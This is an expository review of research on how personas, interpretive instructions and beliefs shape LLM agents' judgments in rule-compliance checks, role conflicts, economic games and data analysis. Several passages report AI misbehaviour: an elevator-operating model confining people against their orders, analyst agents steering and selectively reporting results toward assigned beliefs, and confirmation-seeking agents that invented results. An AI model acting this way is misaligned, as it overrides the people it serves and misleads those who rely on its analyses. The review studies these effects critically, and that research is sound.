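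A program can't count violations of a vague rule, because the rule doesn't settle what a violation is. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 operated an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. During a lockdown for a deadly virus, a couple insisted on going to the lobby. The model locked them in the elevator to keep them safe, then released them because continued confinement risked doing more harm. The laws clearly rank preventing harm above obeying orders, but they don't define harm, so the model had to interpret the term itself.

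To measure how much models disagree about such rules, the researchers adapted 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Five models judged whether responses in real conversations complied with each principle. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. This happened in more than 85% of conversations for two principles, one of which requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

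Five judges can often disagree by chance. If each independently approved 90% of responses, they would disagree on 41% of them, and if each flipped a coin, they would disagree on 94%. Some disagreement may also arise because a rule has little to do with the conversation. For example, it is hard to say whether a recipe indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

He and colleagues then gave the judges one of twelve instructions for reading the rules, based on methods American courts use to interpret statutes. One calls for a narrow reading that keeps to the text, and another for a broad reading that follows the rule's purpose. They tested these instructions on the five rules with the most disagreement. For each rule, judges with no reading instruction disagreed the most or nearly the most.

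Many of the instructions reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few reduced it for the rule about humanity's benefit. The researchers picked these five rules because judges without instructions disagreed about them so much, so instructions may help less with a typical rule.

Rewording a rule can also reduce disagreement. The researchers had a single model apply all twelve reading instructions and measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the judgments match and 1 when they split evenly. Average entropy was 0.265 for a requirement to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and fell to 0.027 when they changed the rule to a ban on promoting or condoning these things. Most of the human reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning. But the ban is easier to satisfy, since a recipe that never mentions torture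 complies without opposing anything, and this may explain some of the extra agreement.

None of these judges had a persona. The experiments varied the models, the reading instructions and the wording of the rules. They show that a vague rule allows different decisions and that instructions on how to read it can change those decisions. A persona might also change them, for example if a cautious persona led a model to read "harm" broadly, but testing this would require giving one model the same rule under different personas.

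In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) came closer to that test by giving six models political personas and having them classify content as harmful or not. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but personas with different politics differed in how readily they called content harmful. Accuracy can stay the same even when a model flags more content. If a persona makes a model flag 20 more posts and 10 of them are harmful, the model gains 10 correct answers and loses 10.

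The study shows that a persona can change how a model applies a vague standard, but it doesn't show why. Two personas might understand "harmful" differently, or they might share a definition and take attacks on their own side more seriously. The study also used personas chosen from the political extremes, so more typical ones would probably differ less.

One way to look for differences in how agents read constraints is to have each agent cite the rule behind its decision. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared the rules that models cited when moderating content under the written policy of the social network Bluesky. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 usually chose the same label, and when they did, they cited similar parts of the policy. When their labels differed, their citations also differed substantially. This suggests that they read the policy differently, although a model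 could also decide first and then look for a supporting rule. These models had no personas, but the same method would work for two personas on one model.

### Ranking constraints that conflict

A role can also conflict with a rule that every agent must follow. Dietrich (2026), in *When Roles Fail*, studied a system where three agents evaluate the same political statement, one critically, one neutrally and one charitably. The charitable agent's prompt tells it to interpret ambiguity positively and consider possible good intentions. All three also have a rule that gives the fact-check precedence.

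The charitable agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, evaluated 30 statements five times each. A second model, Mistral Large, then classified each text by whether it tried to legitimise the statement, undermine it or stay neutral. It classified only 15 of the 150 texts as charitable, compared with 69 as critical and 66 as balanced.

Dietrich then tried a softer prompt, telling the agent to look for a valid core or an understandable intention even when the fact-check contradicted the statement, and not to let the fact-check override its charitable stance. The share of charitable texts rose to 39%. We would expect this if the precedence rule had been limiting the role's effect. But the new prompt also made the role more explicit, and the two figures come from different sets of runs, so the change in precedence may not account for the whole rise.

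The precedence rule gives the fact-check priority when it conflicts with the model's training, but doesn't mention the role. Dietrich describes the rule as placing fact-checks above role instructions, and the agent mostly behaved as if it did. An agent that read the rule more literally could have accepted every correction and still defended the intentions behind the statement. How an agent ranks two constraints can therefore depend on how it interprets the precedence rule.

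Even with the softer prompt, the agent did not write charitably about statements it considered factually poor. It scored the factual quality of each statement, and none of the more than 70 texts about statements it scored as "selectively distorted" counted as charitable, compared with all 40 texts about statements it scored as largely plausible and 51% of texts about opinions and claims it considered unverifiable.

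Dietrich concludes that contradicting facts set an absolute limit on the charitable role, whatever the prompt. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. The agent assigned the scores itself, so an unfavourable view of a statement could have produced both the low score and the critical text. The limit also varied by model. When Mistral Large played the charitable role, 31% of its texts about English statements that it scored as distorted still counted as charitable. (Mistral was classifying its own texts in that test, which may have helped it.)

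Changing the fact-check gives better evidence because the experimenter controls it. For German statements, a different fact-checking model found 2.5 contradictions per statement instead of 1.3, and the share of Claude's texts that counted as charitable fell from 48% to 33%. The same switch had no significant effect on Claude's texts about English statements or on Mistral's texts in either language. So fact-checks can limit a role, but how much depends on the model and the material.

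The critical role had the opposite problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to it in 78% of texts about statements that it scored as distorted, but in none of the 56 texts about statements with a neutral or positive score. The agent kept to both roles best when its view of the facts already supported them. Without a no-persona condition, it is hard to tell how much the role contributed in those cases, because a model without a role might have written much the same text.

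### Advisers who work under different constraints

Agents in different roles can also disagree when they read and obey the shared constraints in the same way. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces CEO-Bench, a test in which a model acts as a chief executive and moves money between business units. The heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing advise it. They share a description of the company, but each has its own objective, private information and veto conditions. The finance adviser protects the company's cash and opposes plans that would push its debt above a threshold. The technology adviser wants to build long-term capabilities and opposes giving a unit more money than it can absorb.

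In one scenario, the company has a platform business in a rapidly growing market but only 8.2 months of cash. The finance adviser warns that a large transfer could prompt a review of the company's loan conditions. The technology adviser favours investing in the platform but says it can't absorb more than 6 percentage points of extra funding until its infrastructure improves. The operations adviser worries about fragile service in another unit. The marketing adviser wants to move 20 to 25% of the money before the opportunity closes.

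The company also has limits on transfers that apply to every plan. Even if all four advisers agreed on exactly what those limits mean, they would still give different advice, because they have different goals and know different things. Each veto condition applies to only one adviser, so these conditions are not task constraints in the narrow sense.

A researcher could test whether the job titles matter by giving all four advisers the same goal, information and thresholds. They could also swap the private information of the finance and technology advisers and see whether the advice depends on the information or the title.

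CEO-Bench instead tests how well a chief executive handles conflicting advice. It builds the conflict into the roles, and one model represents all the advisers' viewpoints and makes the final decision in a single pass. In the platform scenario, five models acting as chief executive moved between 6% and 21% of the money to the platform. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved the most and largely followed the marketing adviser. Gemma moved 14%, more than twice what the technology adviser said the platform could absorb, and still received the second-highest score of the five.

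A chief executive who can't satisfy every adviser has to choose whose limit to exceed. These models chose differently even though they had the same role and instructions. Each model ran only once per scenario, so some of the difference could be run-to-run variation.

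## Do agents follow their role or the payoffs they are shown?

The advisers in CEO-Bench disagreed partly because their roles gave them different goals. In a game, researchers can set each player's payoff for every outcome, work out which action is best given those payoffs, and check whether an agent with a persona takes it. In an environmental policy game by Manoranjan and Gaikwad, agents with personas almost never settled on pollution when it gave the highest payoff. The personas can't be the whole explanation, as the study's title, *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, suggests, because two of the four models never settled on pollution even without them.

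### Payoffs and Nash equilibrium

*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) uses a game small enough to solve by hand. Two players choose at the same time whether to split or steal. Each table cell gives the agent's points first and its partner's second.

| | Partner splits | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Agent splits | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent steals | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

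If the partner splits, the agent gets 5 points for stealing and 3 for splitting. If the partner steals, the agent gets 1 point for stealing and none for splitting. In a single round, stealing earns more points whatever the partner does, and the same is true for the partner. Both stealing is a Nash equilibrium because neither can gain by changing only its own choice, even though both would score higher if they both split.

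If stealing carries a 3-point penalty, it earns 2 points against a partner who splits and −2 against one who steals, while splitting earns 3 and 0. The equilibrium is then for both players to split. An equilibrium can therefore be good or bad for the group, and reaching one shows only that the players' choices fit the payoffs.

### The environmental policy games

Manoranjan and Gaikwad's game has four players with two options each. The industrialist pollutes or produces cleanly, the government regulates or doesn't, the activist campaigns or waits, and the citizen buys green products or cheap ones. These choices give 16 possible outcomes, each with a payoff for every player.

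In 41 of the 53 scenarios, it is an equilibrium for all four agents to take the green option. In one of these, a carbon tax costs polluters more than their profits. In the other 12 scenarios, it is an equilibrium for the industrialist to pollute and nobody to oppose it. In one of these, a trade embargo cuts off the parts needed for clean production, and polluting earns seven times its usual profit.

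The researchers varied whether agents had personas and whether they saw the payoff table or only a story about the situation. They ran every scenario five times per condition with each of four open models, for 205 green runs and 60 harmful runs per cell. No agent saw the others' choices. The table shows how often the four choices formed an equilibrium. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

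| Equilibrium and model | Persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs visible | No persona, payoffs visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, Qwen-7B | 95.6% | 95.6% | 97.6% | 52.7% |
| Green, Qwen-32B | 89.3% | 96.1% | 74.6% | 16.6% |
| Green, Llama-8B | 100% | 97.6% | 99.5% | 93.2% |
| Green, Mistral-7B | 100% | 98.0% | 90.2% | 50.2% |
| Harmful, Qwen-7B | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0% | 65.0% |
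| Harmful, Qwen-32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Harmful, Llama-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful, Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the harmful scenarios, agents with personas almost never reached the equilibrium, even when they could see the payoffs. Removing the personas made a difference only for the Qwen models, and only when the payoffs were visible.

In the green scenarios, removing the personas had the opposite effect, cutting Qwen-32B's rate from 74.6% to 16.6% when payoffs were visible. Manoranjan and Gaikwad highlight a larger drop, from 96.1% to 16.6%, but that drop comes from showing the agents the payoffs, since neither condition had personas.

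The paper also reports that over 99% of the equilibria reached with personas were green. This adds little to the results in the table, because the all-green outcome is an equilibrium only in the green scenarios, and agents with personas hardly ever reached an equilibrium in the others.

### Identity, or socially approved answers?

Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas suppress behaviour that fits the payoffs. The Qwen results support this up to a point, since this behaviour rose from 0% to 90% when the personas were removed, with the same model and payoff table. But the condition without personas also added an instruction to choose by the payoffs. According to the study's appendix, agents were told to look for a Nash equilibrium whenever payoffs were visible, with or without a persona, which reduces the difference in instructions but doesn't remove it.

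All four persona texts also end with a reason to choose the green option. The industrialist's ends with the forecast of harsh regulation, the government's with a warning that "inaction risks future crises", and the activist's with a warning that "silence risks losing momentum". The citizen's says that green products cost more now but bring cleaner communities later. The result may therefore reflect these four texts more than identity in general, and a harder-nosed industrialist might have polluted.

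A rival explanation is that the models default to socially approved answers whether or not they have a role. The condition without personas kept role labels such as "Industrialist" and the descriptions of the options. The industrialist's options were "Maximize profit via lax pollution controls" and "Invest in clean production, accepting lower short-term margins". Even without a persona, a model could easily tell which of these most people would approve of.

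Some of the results fit this explanation well and can be explained without personas. When agents had neither a persona nor a payoff table, no model reached the harmful equilibrium in more than 6.7% of runs, although the stories were written to make clear that polluting was profitable. Llama and Mistral never reached it under any condition.

Approval doesn't explain what happened when agents with personas saw the payoffs. With payoffs hidden, all four agents chose the green option in 28% to 58% of the harmful scenarios' runs, depending on the model. With payoffs visible, this never happened with any model. At least one agent in every run had given up the green option, so the payoffs seem to have influenced agents with personas after all. (The outcome labels in the study's tables need some caution. They count no "Tragedy" outcomes even where Qwen-32B reached equilibrium in 90% of the harmful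 scenarios' runs.)

At least one agent in each of those runs must also have refused the harmful option, or the run would have counted as an equilibrium. Perhaps the industrialist polluted while the activist kept campaigning, both acting in character. If one agent always campaigns, the equilibrium rate is 0% even when the other three follow the payoffs every time, so a rate of 0% does not show that personas changed every agent's decisions.

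Qwen-32B reached equilibrium in only 16.6% of runs in the green scenarios, which counts against both explanations. The model should have chosen green whether removing the persona had let it follow payoffs or it had defaulted to approved answers, because payoffs and approval both favored green. The words "strategic game" may have led it to treat every scenario like Split or Steal, where the selfish choice is correct, without working through the numbers.

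Another possibility is that the green scenarios were harder to solve. In the paper's example payoff table for a harmful scenario, the industrialist earns at least 9.5 by polluting and at most 3 by producing cleanly, so it doesn't need to predict what the other players will do. Choosing is harder for a player whose best option depends on the others' choices.

The researchers also tested reworded personas, which could help separate these explanations. They count seven versions of the persona prompt and describe five variants:

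- a more detailed rewording of the original text
- a bare label, "You are the [role] agent in this game"
- a stereotype, such as a profit-maximising executive who sees regulation as a threat
- the original text with synonyms for the role names, such as "Business Leader"
- the original text plus an instruction to maximise the numerical payoff and use the persona only for style

If identity drives the choices, the ruthless executive should pollute more than the original industrialist, but if approval drives them, the stereotype should make little difference. If telling the agents to maximise payoffs brought back the harmful equilibrium, the persona would look like a default that one sentence can switch off, which is a much weaker effect than overriding the payoffs.

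The study doesn't give an equilibrium rate for each version. It reports that a typical scenario produced 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes across the versions, and some produced five. Manoranjan and Gaikwad attribute this variation to the wording, but their test shows only that the four models varied by similar amounts. Repeated runs of a single version might also have produced more than one outcome.

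The study gives good evidence that replacing these persona prompts with a neutral one changed what the Qwen models did, but much weaker evidence that identity was the reason. A tendency to default to approved answers probably explains part of the results when payoffs were hidden, but neither that tendency nor identity explains all the results in the table.

### What small models can show

Llama and Mistral seem to have been unable to solve the game, rather than following their roles. Both often mentioned payoffs and equilibria when they could see the payoff table, but they never reached the harmful equilibrium. The table has 16 rows of four numbers, and each agent had at most 256 tokens for its answer and explanation.

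The four models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Their results still show that a few sentences of prompt text can reverse the outcome of a simulation, which matters to anyone who uses similar models to study climate policy. But we can't infer from these results whether a current frontier model would behave the same way. Such a model could easily solve a game this small, so if it still avoided the harmful equilibrium, we could rule out inability and take the role and approval explanations more seriously.

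The effect did not shrink with size in the two Qwen models. With payoffs visible, removing the personas changed the larger model's rate by 90 points in the harmful scenarios and 58 in the green ones, compared with 65 and 45 for the smaller model. But two models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

### Inferring what an agent values

Asking whether an agent follows its role or its payoffs assumes that the two are separate. In game theory, a player's payoffs are supposed to include everything the player cares about. If a persona makes an agent care about clean air, and the payoff table it is shown includes only money, giving up money for clean air isn't a mistake. We would need to know what the agent values before we could judge its choices.

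Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to work this out from the agents' choices. They tested three models of 27 to 31 billion parameters with 24 personas that describe what the agent cares about. For example, one cares equally about its own material well-being and the environment, and another cares only about making outcomes equal. The researchers had numerical weights in mind for 23 of the personas but gave the agents only verbal descriptions.

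The agents played three games with a scripted partner whose rule they knew. In one they contributed to a public good, in another they tried to prevent a shared loss, and in the third they harvested a resource that could run out. Every outcome has tokens for the agent (X), tokens for the partner (Y) and an effect on the environment (E). The researchers assume that the agent values an outcome as follows:

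U = (1/10) × { m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE }

The weights m, q and e measure how much the agent cares about material payoffs, equality and the environment, and their absolute values add up to 1. A negative q means the agent likes inequality. The altruism share, a, is the fraction of the material weight that goes to the partner, so an agent with a = 0 cares only about its own tokens when it weighs material payoffs.

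An agent may also fail to choose what it values most. The model therefore gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β is the agent's precision. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at high β it nearly always picks the option it values most. Token sampling uses a formula of the same form, but here the formula describes the choice of an action.

The method can tell a preference from imprecise choosing, even though both can produce the same choices in a single task. In an invented example, an agent can keep 10 tokens, or take 8 and give its partner 6, and it picks the generous option half the time. It might be choosing at random. Or it might care only about material payoffs and have an altruism share of 0.25, which makes the two options equal in value. Giving up 2 tokens lowers the generous option's value by 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, and the partner's 6 tokens raise it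 by 0.25 × 6 = 1.5.

If the partner's gain rises to 18 tokens, the generous option is worth 0.25 × 18 − 1.5 = 3 tokens more to the partly altruistic agent, or 0.3 after dividing by 10. With a precision of 10, this agent picks the generous option 95% of the time, since 1/(1 + exp(−3)) ≈ 0.95. The random agent still picks it half the time, so changing the payoffs distinguishes two agents that looked identical in the original choice.

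Abels and colleagues did this with 500 scenarios per game, and repeated 100 of them ten times to see how much choices varied. Their full model also allows for short-sighted planning, placing less value on later rounds, a tendency to repeat the last action, and occasional random choices. They caution that different causes can explain the same choice. A small contribution, for example, could come from selfishness or poor planning, and it may not always be possible to tell which from the data.

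The inferred weights correlated strongly with the intended ones, at 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games. The match was closest at the extremes, where personas with an intended altruism share of 0 had an average inferred share of 0.05, and those with an intended share of 1 averaged 0.93.

Finer distinctions between personas mostly disappeared. Personas meant to put a third of their weight on material payoffs and personas meant to put half there had almost the same weights, 0.47 and 0.48. The weights also varied by game. The persona that cared only about the environment should have had an environmental weight of 1. It averaged 0.99 in the loss-prevention game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 when harvesting the shared resource.

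These gaps seem to be more than estimation errors. The model predicted new choices less well when the weights were fixed at their intended values than when it estimated them, even though it could adjust precision and the other habits in both cases. The agents seem to have roughly followed their intended priorities but applied them somewhat differently in each game.

This suggests that a persona with a clear goal can change what an agent pursues while the agent still responds to the payoffs. It is less informative about identity, because the persona texts state the goals outright.

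Without a persona, all three models in the same study had altruism shares close to zero in every game. In separate one-off choice tasks, such as dividing money with another person, they valued the other person's payoff about as much as their own and gave the environment a high weight. So these newer models seem to default to approved answers in some settings, but they didn't in the games, which had several competing goals. We shouldn't assume that this default explains an agent's behaviour in a game unless the study measured it there.

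### Splitting 100 coins

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide 100 coins, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about coins should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject low offers, and proposers tend to offer close to half.

In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) had three models play both roles, with 1,000 agents per condition. Each persona came from a respondent to an American survey and included measurements of traits such as altruism, patience and willingness to punish. One version of the personas used 21 of these measurements and another used six.

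Without personas, the models accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins. Models given personas rejected more of the unfair offers, so they earned fewer coins but behaved more like people. The table gives the Wasserstein distance, in hundredths, between the models' choices and those of human players. This distance reflects how much of one distribution must move, and how far, to match the other.

| Model | Responder: no persona | 6 traits | 21 traits | Proposer: no persona | 6 traits | 21 traits |
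|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.289 | 0.137 | 0.090 | 1.13 | 0.961 | 0.923 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.213 | 0.141 | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.227 | 0.082 | 0.172 | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

Giving GPT-4o 21 traits reduced its distance from human responders by 69%, but its distance from human proposers by only 18%. Kitadai and colleagues suggest that proposing is harder to steer because a proposer has to anticipate the responder's reaction. Gemini, however, was closer to human players in both roles when given six traits than when given 21.

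Some of the improvement may come from differences between the prompts rather than from the traits themselves. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so 1,000 proposers with the same prompt should give nearly the same answer, whereas people's answers vary. Any text that differed between agents could add variety and might bring the distribution closer to the human one. Giving agents irrelevant personal details, such as a favourite colour, would show how much of the improvement comes from variety alone.

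Gemini offered 40 coins almost every time without a persona, and its offers clustered tightly around 50 with either set of traits. Having a persona seems to have affected its offers more than which persona it had. The human players and the survey respondents were different people, so the study can't test whether an agent with a particular person's traits bargains as that person would.

### When the model matters more than the persona

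Leon and colleagues tested 20 personas in repeated games of Split or Steal, conducted in Portuguese. The agents ran on four small models and played 160 sessions of 15 rounds against a partner run by GPT-4.1 mini. Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds, and exactly one player stole in fewer than 11%.

Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral 3, chose to split almost regardless of persona, while Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 varied more. So an agent given the persona of a car salesman who always thinks of his own pocket could still be a reliable partner if it ran on phi4. Llama and Mistral showed a similar result in the environmental games, where removing the persona also made little difference to some outcomes.

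The personas that the researchers classed as prosocial or principled cooperated most consistently. The "analytical" personas were the most likely to steal from a partner who split, ahead of the self-interested ones. But there were only two analytical personas, a detached rationalist and a risk-loving student, and the researchers charted the group differences without testing them statistically.

The high rate of splitting is also hard to interpret. In repeated play, even an agent that cares only about points might split because it expects its partner to return the favour. The study had no agents without a persona for comparison. Agents running on Ministral often announced their decision at the end of their message, before their partner had chosen, which may have made the partner's choice easier.

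### When users write the instructions

Researchers wrote the personas in all of the experiments above, but *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra) studied buyer and seller agents that ordinary people had instructed. The outcomes varied at least as much as when people bargained with each other, and they depended on who had written the prompt.

Testing agents with prompts written by users is closer to how people will use them, but the cause of any differences in their decisions is harder to identify. One user might tell an agent to be friendly, which is a trait, while another gives it a minimum price, which is a rule of conduct. A single prompt can easily contain both.

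## Do agents with different beliefs draw different conclusions from the same data?

An agent analyzing survey data has to decide whom to include, what to measure and what to adjust for. Its beliefs could influence each of these decisions, and there is no payoff table for checking its choices. When Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing beliefs about immigration, the agents tended to report opposing results from the same survey. In a second large experiment, on other datasets, beliefs alone made only a modest difference, but instructing agents to look for supporting evidence made a large one.

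### Why one dataset allows many answers

In 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published an experiment in which 29 research teams used the same dataset to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, 2026). The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players than for lighter-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to nearly three times the odds (2.93) (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, *ForkSCOPE*, 2026).

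Teams can disagree this much without anyone making a mistake. Suppose darker-skinned players play in defence more often, and defenders get more red cards. One team compares defenders only with defenders, so that position can't distort the result. Another team leaves position out because prejudice might affect who plays where, in which case adjusting for position would hide part of the bias. Both teams have a good reason for their choice, but they get different numbers. Ten such choices, each with two reasonable options, allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 analyses.

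The teams' prior beliefs did not explain the spread in the red-card results, as Allen and Peterson note in *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026). The results depended more on which other variables a team adjusted for and what kind of statistical model it used.

A later project, led by Nate Breznau, asked more than 70 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The organisers' analysis, published in 2022, left 95.2% of the variation in results unexplained and found no link between the results and the researchers' characteristics. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) analysed 1,253 estimates from 71 teams in the same project and found that they differed with the teams' views on immigration. Team members had said before the analysis whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The average estimate was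 −0.019 among anti-immigration teams, −0.008 among moderate teams and 0.014 among pro-immigration teams. Adjusting for the teams' size, experience and academic disciplines widened the gap between the anti- and pro-immigration teams from 0.033 to 0.085 (standard error 0.031).

Five design choices accounted for about two-thirds of the adjusted gap. One was whether to measure immigration as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or a flow (net arrivals per year). Borjas and Breznau argue that the 2022 analysis missed the role of ideology because it held such choices constant. If anti-immigration teams get negative results by choosing stocks, a comparison among teams that all chose stocks will hide most of the effect.

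This finding is disputed, and it rests on a sample in which only nine of the 71 teams were anti-immigration. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that a coding error dropped 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis, and that the effect is no longer significant once those estimates are restored. In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau call the claim of a coding error false and stand by their conclusions.

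Even if the gap is real, a team's views on immigration may be correlated with its training or choice of field. Researchers can't randomly assign political views to people, but they can choose which belief each agent gets.

### Opposing beliefs on four questions

Agents can disagree without having different beliefs. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that data analyses also vary from run to run. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents without personas study ten years of trading in one investment fund. The agents' estimates of the yearly change in trading volume varied widely, and 95% of that variation came from whether an agent measured volume in dollars or shares.

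Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents per persona on each of four questions, 160 agents in all.

| Question | Data | Opposing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Does immigration affect support for the welfare state? | International survey, about 152,000 people | Anti- and pro-immigration |
| Does coffee affect health? | US health and nutrition survey of adults | Anti- and pro-coffee |
| Does social media affect teenagers' mental health? | US survey, about 51,000 high-school students | Believer and sceptic |
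| Does the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affect body mass index? | American Gut Project, 5,912 people | Believer and sceptic |

The prompts did not include instructions to reach a particular result. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents. Each agent worked through ten rounds of ten models and could see its earlier results as it went, then chose one model as its main finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

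On all four questions, agents' reported results differed in the direction of their beliefs. Pro-coffee agents reported more positive effects of coffee than anti-coffee agents, and believers reported larger effects than sceptics. On immigration, the average gap between the two personas was 0.020 (p = 0.00018). This means that their estimates of how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one point differed by 2 percentage points. The agents' gap was 72% of the gap among human teams, which was 0.028.

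The 72% figure is less reliable than it looks. Miao and colleagues sorted the 42 human teams by whether they expected immigration to reduce support for welfare, which isn't the same as wanting tougher immigration laws. The percentage may also compare two different scales, because the agents reported changes in probability, whereas *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) describes the human estimates as measured in standard deviations.

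Comparing Z statistics avoids the problem of units. A Z statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually call a result significant if Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The two groups of agents differed by 5.7 on this scale and the human teams by 0.6, so the agents' gap was about nine times as large. Since the agents' effect estimates differed by no more than the human ones, the agents must typically have reported much smaller standard errors, which would make their conclusions look far more certain to a reader.

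Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year, which should remove any real link between immigration and attitudes to welfare. Agents with opposing beliefs still reported opposing results, with an average gap of 0.008. This is strong evidence that analytical choices alone can produce a disagreement. But the gap was only 40% as large as on the real data, so the real data seem to have contained more patterns that agents could use to reach opposing results. A shuffle can also leave some patterns by chance, and an agent that fits a hundred models has a good chance of finding them.

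The gap also appeared when the researchers replaced Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4. It appeared again when the agents couldn't choose what to estimate, because the researchers had told them all in advance to estimate the effect of immigrant stock on one combined measure of support for welfare.

### Whether reviewers could tell

Most of the opposing reports looked sound to reviewers. After another agent repaired faulty statistical methods, an AI reviewer, GPT-5.4, passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), and the pass rates of opposing personas did not differ significantly. The results above cover only the analyses that passed this review. Three reviewers with PhD-level statistical training then judged each of 40 analyses without knowing that an AI had produced them. At least two of the three passed 31 analyses (78%).

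The AI reviewer and the human majority gave the same verdict on 28 of the 40, or 70%. As with the surgical chairs, much of this agreement could be luck, because both passed most analyses. If the AI passed these 40 at its overall rate, two unrelated reviewers with the same pass rates would agree this often:

(0.86 × 0.78) + (0.14 × 0.22) ≈ 70%

Miao and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that is less sensitive to lopsided pass rates. Its value is 0.52, which they call moderate. Both kinds of reviewer evidently found most of the analyses acceptable, but there is little evidence that they agreed on which ones were unacceptable.

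The reviewers also saw only a summary of the final analysis, which gave the outcome, the measure of immigration, the sample, the controls and the statistical method. Readers of a published paper see about the same information. They can judge from it whether the analysis is defensible, but they can't tell that the agent had picked it from a hundred analyses.

### Exploration and selection

Because the agents logged every model, Miao and colleagues could see when opposing personas diverged. In round 1, their average results were nearly identical on all four questions. The gap then widened each round as the agents used their earlier results to decide what to try next, and again at the end when each agent picked the result to report.

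They call the growth in the gap between rounds 1 and 10 exploration, and the further jump from the round 10 average to the reported result selection. In an invented example, the gap is 0.001 in round 1, 0.012 in round 10 and 0.020 in the final reports, so exploration contributes 0.011 and selection 0.008. In the experiment, both contributed substantially on every question.

When exploring models, pro- and anti-immigration agents each leaned towards the measure of immigration that favoured their belief. Among the 4,392 models that passed review, those that measured immigration as a stock had much lower odds of a positive estimate (odds ratio 0.11), and those that used flows had much higher odds (odds ratio 5.3). Compared with anti-immigration agents, pro-immigration agents had 2.2 times the odds of using flows and 0.62 times the odds of using stocks. The two sides' estimates still overlapped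 a great deal, and 71% of all estimates were negative.

The agents' notes show how a belief can affect the next step in an analysis. Two agents fitted nearly the same simple model, which compared people across all countries at once, and both got small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent noted that the effects were "consistently negative" and indicated less support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds", meaning that countries with many immigrants may differ from others in ways that also affect attitudes to welfare. It planned to add country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time.

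The pro-immigration agent's objection is a good one, and many statisticians would raise it whatever they thought of immigration. But the other agent didn't raise it about a result it expected. Models with country fixed effects were on average more likely to give negative estimates, so the planned correction wasn't an obvious way to get a positive result, and the pro-immigration agent may not have been steering towards a known answer. A simpler explanation is that it kept looking after an unwelcome result. An agent that keeps looking only after unwelcome results will tend to stop at a welcome one.

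The instructions may have strengthened both stages of the drift. Every round began with the sentence "Recall your perspective on this research question." The task prompt also instructed agents to vary their methods and noted that different controls can change the sign of the result.

### Beliefs compared with orders to find support

Bertran and colleagues tested beliefs and explicit instructions side by side in 4,946 runs with four language models (two versions of Claude and two of Alibaba's Qwen3). The agents analysed three datasets. The first was the red-card data from 2018. The second came from a randomised trial, and agents used it to test whether AI assistance increased the time programmers needed for a task. The third was a long-running US election survey, which agents used to test whether people who watch more TV news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. The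 researchers fixed in advance which quantity every agent had to estimate, and each agent then had to say whether the data supported the hypothesis.

All five personas were expert statisticians. The table shows how their prompts differed and how many runs an AI auditor excluded for serious faults, such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity.

| Persona | What its prompt says about the hypothesis | Runs excluded |
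|---|---|---|
| Negative | It is probably false, and the agent should expect to disconfirm it | 21% |
| Standard | Nothing | 23% |
| Positive | The agent is already convinced that it is true | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | The agent should search exhaustively for the strongest defensible support and present that as the main result | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | The same, but maximising support is the main goal, however the agent does it | 57% |

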